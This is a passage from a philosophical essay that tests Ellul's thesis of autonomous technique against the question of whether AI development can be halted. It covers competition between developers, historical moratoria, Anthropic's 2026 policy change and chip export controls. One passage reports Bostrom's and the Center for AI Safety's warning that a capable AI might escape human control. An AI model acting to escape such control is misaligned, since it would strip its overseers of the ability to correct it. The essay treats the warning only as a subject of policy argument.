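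The "if" in Ellul's forecast is the best textual evidence against calling him a fatalist, since a fatalist would not make the forecast conditional. But Ellul says only what will happen if people give in, not that resistance would work. In the same foreword he denies individuals any influence "here and now" and says he can see "no breach in the system of technical necessity". One can reconcile these statements by reading the last two as reports on the 1960s rather than permanent truths. In that case Ellul is a determinist about his own time who leaves the future open, which is still determinism, though more moderate than his critics describe.

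Elwell also argues that free will does not enter into Ellul's analysis because sociology deals with groups and structures. He notes that Ellul thought modern people no more determined than their ancestors, who had to obey custom, family and church. Neither point answers the charge of determinism. Ellul's critics are mostly asking whether people acting together can redirect technology, and they can ask this without a theory of free will. Saying that society has always determined people only extends the determinism further back. John Coleman, whose 2012 review Elwell quotes, puts the objection well when he says that social structures depend on acceptance and cooperation, which people can withdraw, as they do in revolutions.

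Other defenders look to Ellul's religious writing. Ellul regarded his sociology and his theology as two halves of one work and called their relation dialectical, meaning that each half opposes and needs the other. David Gill, the society's founding president, had studied the theological half in *The Word of God in the Ethics of Jacques Ellul* (1984). *The Technological Society* describes a world of necessity, and *The Ethics of Freedom* answers it with the freedom that Ellul believed God gives. The foreword to *The Technological Society* contains a secular version of this dialectic, in which people win freedom again and again by overcoming what constrains them. *The future (and the now) according to Jacques Ellul* (2012), an article in the journal *Futures*, also discusses dialectics and argues that he is "perhaps not as deterministic or fatalistic" as some critics claim.

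The dialectic shows that readers who know only the sociology have an incomplete picture of Ellul, but it is a weak defence of the sociology. If freedom has to come from God, nothing within society provides it, which is what the critics say he believed. A reader who does not share his faith is left with the half of the work that describes necessity.

Ellul can also be read as trying to alert people to a danger. Elwell says he wanted to raise awareness of what might follow if technique developed without critical oversight, and so prompt action. Swer thinks so-called determinists in general write "to inform and empower". This reading may well be right about Ellul's motives, and it explains why he exaggerates. But people can warn of something they believe is unstoppable, so we cannot infer what Ellul claimed from his purpose in writing. Ellul himself did not think awareness was enough. In *The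 Technological System* he mocked writers who expected "a miraculous control by a simple awareness of the entire system", as though people had only to change their values and, "poof! Technology has no more power."

### What could count against the thesis

Elwell's most useful point is that we should judge the theory by its accuracy, however gloomy it is. He believes it has proved accurate. Since 1954, he argues, organisations have become larger and more centralised, and surveillance and propaganda have become far more effective. He says the theory also explains automation, alienation, drug abuse, political polarisation and fascism. This is too generous. Marx or Max Weber would also have led us to expect several of these developments, so they are weak evidence for Ellul's theory in particular.

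Elwell has reservations about Ellul's thesis, and some are more serious than he acknowledges. He says that Ellul played down the role of governments and firms in starting innovations. The American military, for instance, paid for an early electronic computer because it needed artillery calculations, and later for the network that became the internet. Elwell also says that corporate elites have blocked technical developments that did not suit them. If he is right, the existing state of technique did not by itself determine what came next.

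A harder problem is that Ellul and his defenders can explain away almost any counterexample. In 1964 Ellul described pacifism, communism and other protest movements as safety valves that helped people adjust to the system. Elwell grants that later movements stopped some developments and won real reforms, but says they too are carriers of technique because they use offices, publicity and regulation. By this reasoning, a movement confirms the thesis whether it fails or succeeds. Evidence can't then count against the thesis, because it no longer predicts anything about what movements can achieve.

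Ellul was more willing than this to let events change his mind. Elwell quotes him as saying he was more pessimistic before 1968 than after, because the student revolts showed that "we were not truly conditioned". In *Changer de révolution* (1982) he went further and suggested that small computers might make it possible to decentralise work and administration, if people made a political decision to use them that way. By *The Technological Bluff* (1988) he had concluded that the opportunity was gone and that computers had strengthened the existing system.

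This episode answers the charge of determinism better than anything in the foreword does. For a few years Ellul thought that the same machines could lead to two different societies and that politics would decide between them. He gave up that hope because of what he believed had happened, which suggests that a different outcome would have counted against his thesis. But if there really was a choice in 1982, technique was not fully autonomous then, and Ellul needed to explain why he had earlier been so sure that it was.

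A fair test would therefore leave aside regulations, which Ellul counts as technique, and look for lasting refusals of a technology. Hanks and Hanks discuss the case of Japan, whose rulers suppressed firearms because guns undermined the samurai and the feudal order. The suppression lasted for as long as the country remained isolated, but Japan took up arms production again in the nineteenth century, when foreign powers seemed threatening. Hanks and Hanks take this to show both that a society can give up a particular technology and that the general tendency is towards technical progress. But a threat from other states ended the refusal, and rivalry between states is a political cause. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has since put such rivalry at the centre of his account of technological change. To count the case as evidence for the autonomy of technique, Ellul would have to show that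 technique itself produced the rivalry.

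## Does the thesis show that AI cannot be stopped?

Writers on artificial intelligence have used Ellul to support quite different conclusions. Heystee (2023) draws the bleakest in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety. They warn that a very capable AI might one day escape human control. Heystee answers that technology is already out of control, "not a future potentiality, but a present reality", because society pursues efficiency rather than ends that people have freely chosen. In Heystee's view, nobody can switch this pursuit off, since it isn't a machine and most people willingly take part in it.

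Others find a call to resist in the same books. In *Jacques Ellul*, a review of two new French volumes for Nonfiction.fr, Caraco (2026) reads the work as "a call to lucidity and awakening" about certain technologies "presented as inevitable". He adds that it offers more to individuals than to collective action. Azaïs also draws on Ellul in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, and the editors introduce the essay by calling the supposed autonomy of AI "merely an inverted reflection of our current passivity".

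In *You Don't Have to Use AI*, the theologian Brad East (2026) tells readers, "You remain free to say no." He points out that it is odd for believers in an inevitable AI future to urge everyone to join in, since that future would arrive without anyone's help.

These writers disagree less than they seem to. East asks whether a person has to use AI, and Caraco asks how people should think about it. Someone could follow the advice of both while companies kept training larger models. Only Heystee's argument bears directly on whether anyone can stop the development of AI.

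### From the whole to the part

The argument from Ellul can be set out in three lines:

1. Technique as a whole grows without anyone's decision.
2. AI is part of technique.
3. Therefore nobody can stop AI.

Caraco thinks AI fits Ellul's definition of technique perfectly, although Ellul knew only AI's beginnings. But even if we grant both premises, it doesn't follow that AI cannot be stopped, because a claim about technique as a whole may not hold for a particular technique. A city council can close a street even if traffic across the city grows every year without anyone planning it. Drivers will probably find other routes, just as Ellul would expect engineers and investors to turn to other techniques if AI were stopped.

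The argument also wrongly treats "without anyone's decision" as if it meant "whatever anyone decides". Nobody chose the class structure that snowmobiles brought to the Skolt Sámi, but the herders might have prevented it. People may likewise be able to slow even the growth of technique as a whole, though none of them chose it.

Heystee fills the gap in the argument with a premise from Ellul, that techniques are so tightly linked that "we cannot reject certain parts of technique without rejecting the whole". Heystee's example is nuclear energy, which on this account could not develop without the bomb. The wartime bomb project did pay for the first reactors, but about thirty countries now generate nuclear power and only nine have nuclear weapons. Canada and Japan, among others, built power stations without building bombs. The order in which two techniques were first developed does not show that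 later users must adopt both.

A better version of the repair relies on how general AI is. Heystee expects mining, schooling and town planning all to depend on it, and so could almost any work that consists of handling information. If so, stopping AI would mean stopping much of the ensemble, which Ellul thinks nobody can do.

If people stopped AI, technique could still grow through its other parts. Ellul's thesis that technique keeps growing would therefore show that AI cannot be stopped only if stopping AI also made growth collapse everywhere else. But Ellul made his case for rapid growth in 1954, when AI hardly existed, so by his own evidence technique can grow without it.

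A defender could reply that dependence comes later. Technique once grew without electricity too, and no modern government could now switch the power off. This is a good reply, but it applies only to systems that people already use. A halt to training more capable systems would leave the existing ones running, and no hospital or school depends on a system that nobody has built. The generality of AI therefore makes it increasingly hard to withdraw, but gives much less reason to think that people could not stop developing it at a given point. The main exception is financial, because investors who have paid for data centres in the expectation of better models will lose money if the models never come, and so will resist a halt.

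Heystee also concedes in a footnote that if enough individuals take a stand against technique, they may change the direction of society in ways that nobody can foresee. That is hard to reconcile with the main text, where Heystee writes that the social forces behind AI "do not listen" to calls for a pause. Azaïs recalls the best-known call, a March 2023 petition in which prominent researchers and businesspeople asked for a six-month moratorium. The companies went on regardless. But companies and governments are made up of people who could have listened, and their refusal in 2023 is evidence of their priorities that year rather than of a law of technique.

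### "If we don't, someone else will"

The people who build AI rarely appeal to Ellul. When they explain why they can't stop, they usually talk about their competitors, much as Norbert Wiener did in 1947. This argument is separate from Ellul's and better, because it depends only on the claim that others will carry on with whatever one party gives up, not on a premise about technique as a whole.

In his 2015 paper on technological determinism, Allan Dafoe built this idea into a general theory that he calls "military–economic adaptationism". When a technology makes a state stronger or a firm richer, those that adopt it gain on those that refuse, which must then copy them, submit to them or go out of business. After enough rounds of competition, nearly all the survivors have the technology, and it seems to have imposed itself. Dafoe thinks the findings depend on the scale of the study. A historian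 of a single decade may find groups arguing over a design, as Pinch and Bijker did with the bicycle, while someone who compares societies over centuries finds them all moving in the same direction.

Dafoe's account explains much of what impressed Ellul, including why engineers and ministers feel they have no choice, without assuming that technique follows its own laws. If rivalry is the cause, an agreement between rivals might be enough for people to regain control, whereas it would make no difference if technique developed by its own laws. Restraint is then a coordination problem, in which no party can safely hold back alone but all of them could hold back together.

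That problem is easier or harder depending on what the rivals want. Suppose two developers each choose whether to pause or continue. The numbers are illustrative, and higher ones mean outcomes the developers like better.

| Choices | If each mainly wants to win | If each mainly fears the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 4 each |
| One continues, one pauses | 4 for the one that continues, 1 for the other | 3 for the one that continues, 1 for the other |
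| Both continue | 2 each | 2 each |

Developers who mainly want to win do better by continuing, whatever the rival does, even though both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, so an agreement between them needs inspection and penalties. Developers who mainly fear the danger would rather pause if the other does too. Their payoffs might be 4 for a joint pause, 3 for continuing alone, 2 for a joint race and 1 for pausing alone. If *p* is the chance that the rival will pause, pausing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pausing is better when *p* is above one half. If each developer thinks the chance is lower than that, both will continue, although both would prefer to pause together.

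In this situation, believing that nobody can stop AI helps make it true. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises recent accounts of AI risk for leaving out such effects and for describing societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. One of his examples is Robert Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. He also borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Competition puts pressure on that decision, but the pressure also comes from people.

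The pressure to race may be weaker than the racers think. According to a critique published by Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, AI competition differs from a race because it has no finish line. The critique also describes AI knowledge as "leaky" because rivals copy and reverse-engineer it so quickly that racing ahead often speeds them up. If that is right, a leader that slowed down would also slow some of its followers, and would give up less than it feared. However, leaks would make a lasting ban harder to maintain, since they make it easier for a newcomer to catch up with what the leaders have already done.

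The argument that "someone else will" build it also leaves out the timing. If the runner-up is two years behind, a pause by the leader may delay the technology by up to two years, which could matter a great deal to anyone trying to make it safe.

### Two cases of restraint

In 1974 biologists had just learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. That July Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The request had no legal force, but scientists appear to have respected it.

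The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. But the participants wanted to defer the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on these ideas for the research it funded, with four levels of physical containment and a list of forbidden experiments. It relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

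Winner, writing soon afterwards, understandably read the moratorium as a sign of weakness. The scientists asked for a delay, not an end to the research, and what followed was a set of rules for carrying on. An Ellulian would add that the safety measures were themselves new techniques. This is fair as evidence about the ensemble. But the episode counts against the claim that nobody can stop a particular line of research, because people did stop one, in a highly competitive field and without a government order. The moratorium ended because most of those involved came to think they could do the work safely, not because control had failed.

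Most differences between AI and recombinant DNA research make AI harder to pause. The biologists were a small community, largely dependent on public grants, with no products to sell. A delay of some months did them little harm, and they could say precisely which experiments they feared and what containment would let them continue. AI companies already have customers and investors, and they have not agreed on a safeguard equivalent to the weakened bacterium the biologists used for containment.

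Biological weapons are a tougher test of the thesis, because the restraint has lasted for more than fifty years and involves rival states. President Nixon renounced them for the United States in November 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile them, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The convention has no inspectors. After signing it, the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

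Although another state did continue, the United States did not restart its own offensive biological weapons programme, and most states have never had one. The argument from competition correctly predicts the cheating, but it does not explain why so many others held back. Part of the reason is that states find it easier to renounce something they do not much want. Germs make poor weapons because they act slowly and may infect the side that uses them, and the United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

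AI is harder to give up than biological weapons were, because armies and businesses both expect large benefits from it. But it may be easier to inspect. A biological weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant, whereas developers train the most capable AI systems on many specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. The Biological Weapons Convention did not ban medical biology, so its closest counterpart would be a ban on certain kinds of AI rather than on the whole field.

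### Winner's conditions in 2026

Winner's three conditions for self-augmentation (willingness to use innovations, a system for producing them and a stock of techniques to build on) offer a way to examine AI today without assuming that it can or cannot be stopped.

Large organisations are very willing to adopt AI. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, reports that the accounting firm KPMG is making Claude available to all of its more than 276,000 employees. An employee there may still be free to refuse it, as East insists, but colleagues and managers will be using it. The public is less favourable, and Caraco writes that AI now arouses more fear and protest than hope even in the United States. People who fear a technology may still use it, but their fear gives politicians a reason to restrict it.

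In 2026 the system for producing AI became harder for its own members to halt. Since 2023 Anthropic had been committed to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, but it removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

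This seems to fit Dafoe's theory, but Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise already had an escape clause. From its second version, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely. They also see a drawback to dropping the promise, because an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act together.

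Anthropic also kept the idea of delay. Under the February version, it would delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, for as long as it kept a significant lead. It would also delay if all its competitors at that level had strong safety measures and its own did not yet match them. These are the promises of a developer that would pause if others did. But they depend on evidence about rivals that Anthropic admits it will often lack, so they are unlikely to produce a pause unless someone supplies that evidence. Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers.

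Governments can do more about the stock of techniques, at least where it is hardware. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-owned customers. The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from renting abroad the chips they could not import.

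The rule is good evidence that a state can interfere with something AI developers need, but not that states want less AI. When BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced the rule, it also declared its commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". The United States is trying to slow a rival while continuing to develop AI itself. The same controls could one day help enforce a joint limit, since anyone who licenses chips has to find out where they are, but nobody has yet agreed on one.

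The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks, and in Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that human beings, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step slowed development. But regular talks would be one of the few ways for each side to learn what the other is doing and revise its estimate of whether the other would hold back.

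### Cannot, hard to, probably will not

People who call AI unstoppable may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that AI *cannot be stopped* means that nothing any group of people could do together would stop it. One workable way to stop it is enough to refute this. If the American and Chinese governments, the leading developers and the few firms that make the most advanced chips all agreed to train no stronger systems, progress in the most capable models would halt, probably for years. Neither Ellul's thesis nor the argument from competition shows that such an agreement is impossible, and nobody has shown it in any other way.

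To say that AI *is hard to stop* is to say that stopping it would require the parties to give up expected profits and military advantages, find ways to check on one another, and keep the agreement going as better methods made it possible to train a given system with fewer chips. Strong evidence supports this claim, including the removal of Anthropic's pledge.

The claim that AI *will probably not be stopped* is a forecast, so it needs a date and a definition of stopping. A six-month pause and a permanent ban have very different chances of happening. Someone who puts the chance of a binding international halt within ten years at one in ten thinks that it is unlikely but possible.

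The forecast may well be correct for the next few years, given what governments and companies were doing in late 2026. But unlike a weather forecast, it can affect what it predicts, because the people whose behaviour it predicts can hear it. Moltke told the Kaiser that nobody could stop the trains, and the army kept to its timetable. A minister or chief executive who hears that AI cannot be stopped has less reason to find out whether a rival would agree to stop, which makes either of them less likely to stop.
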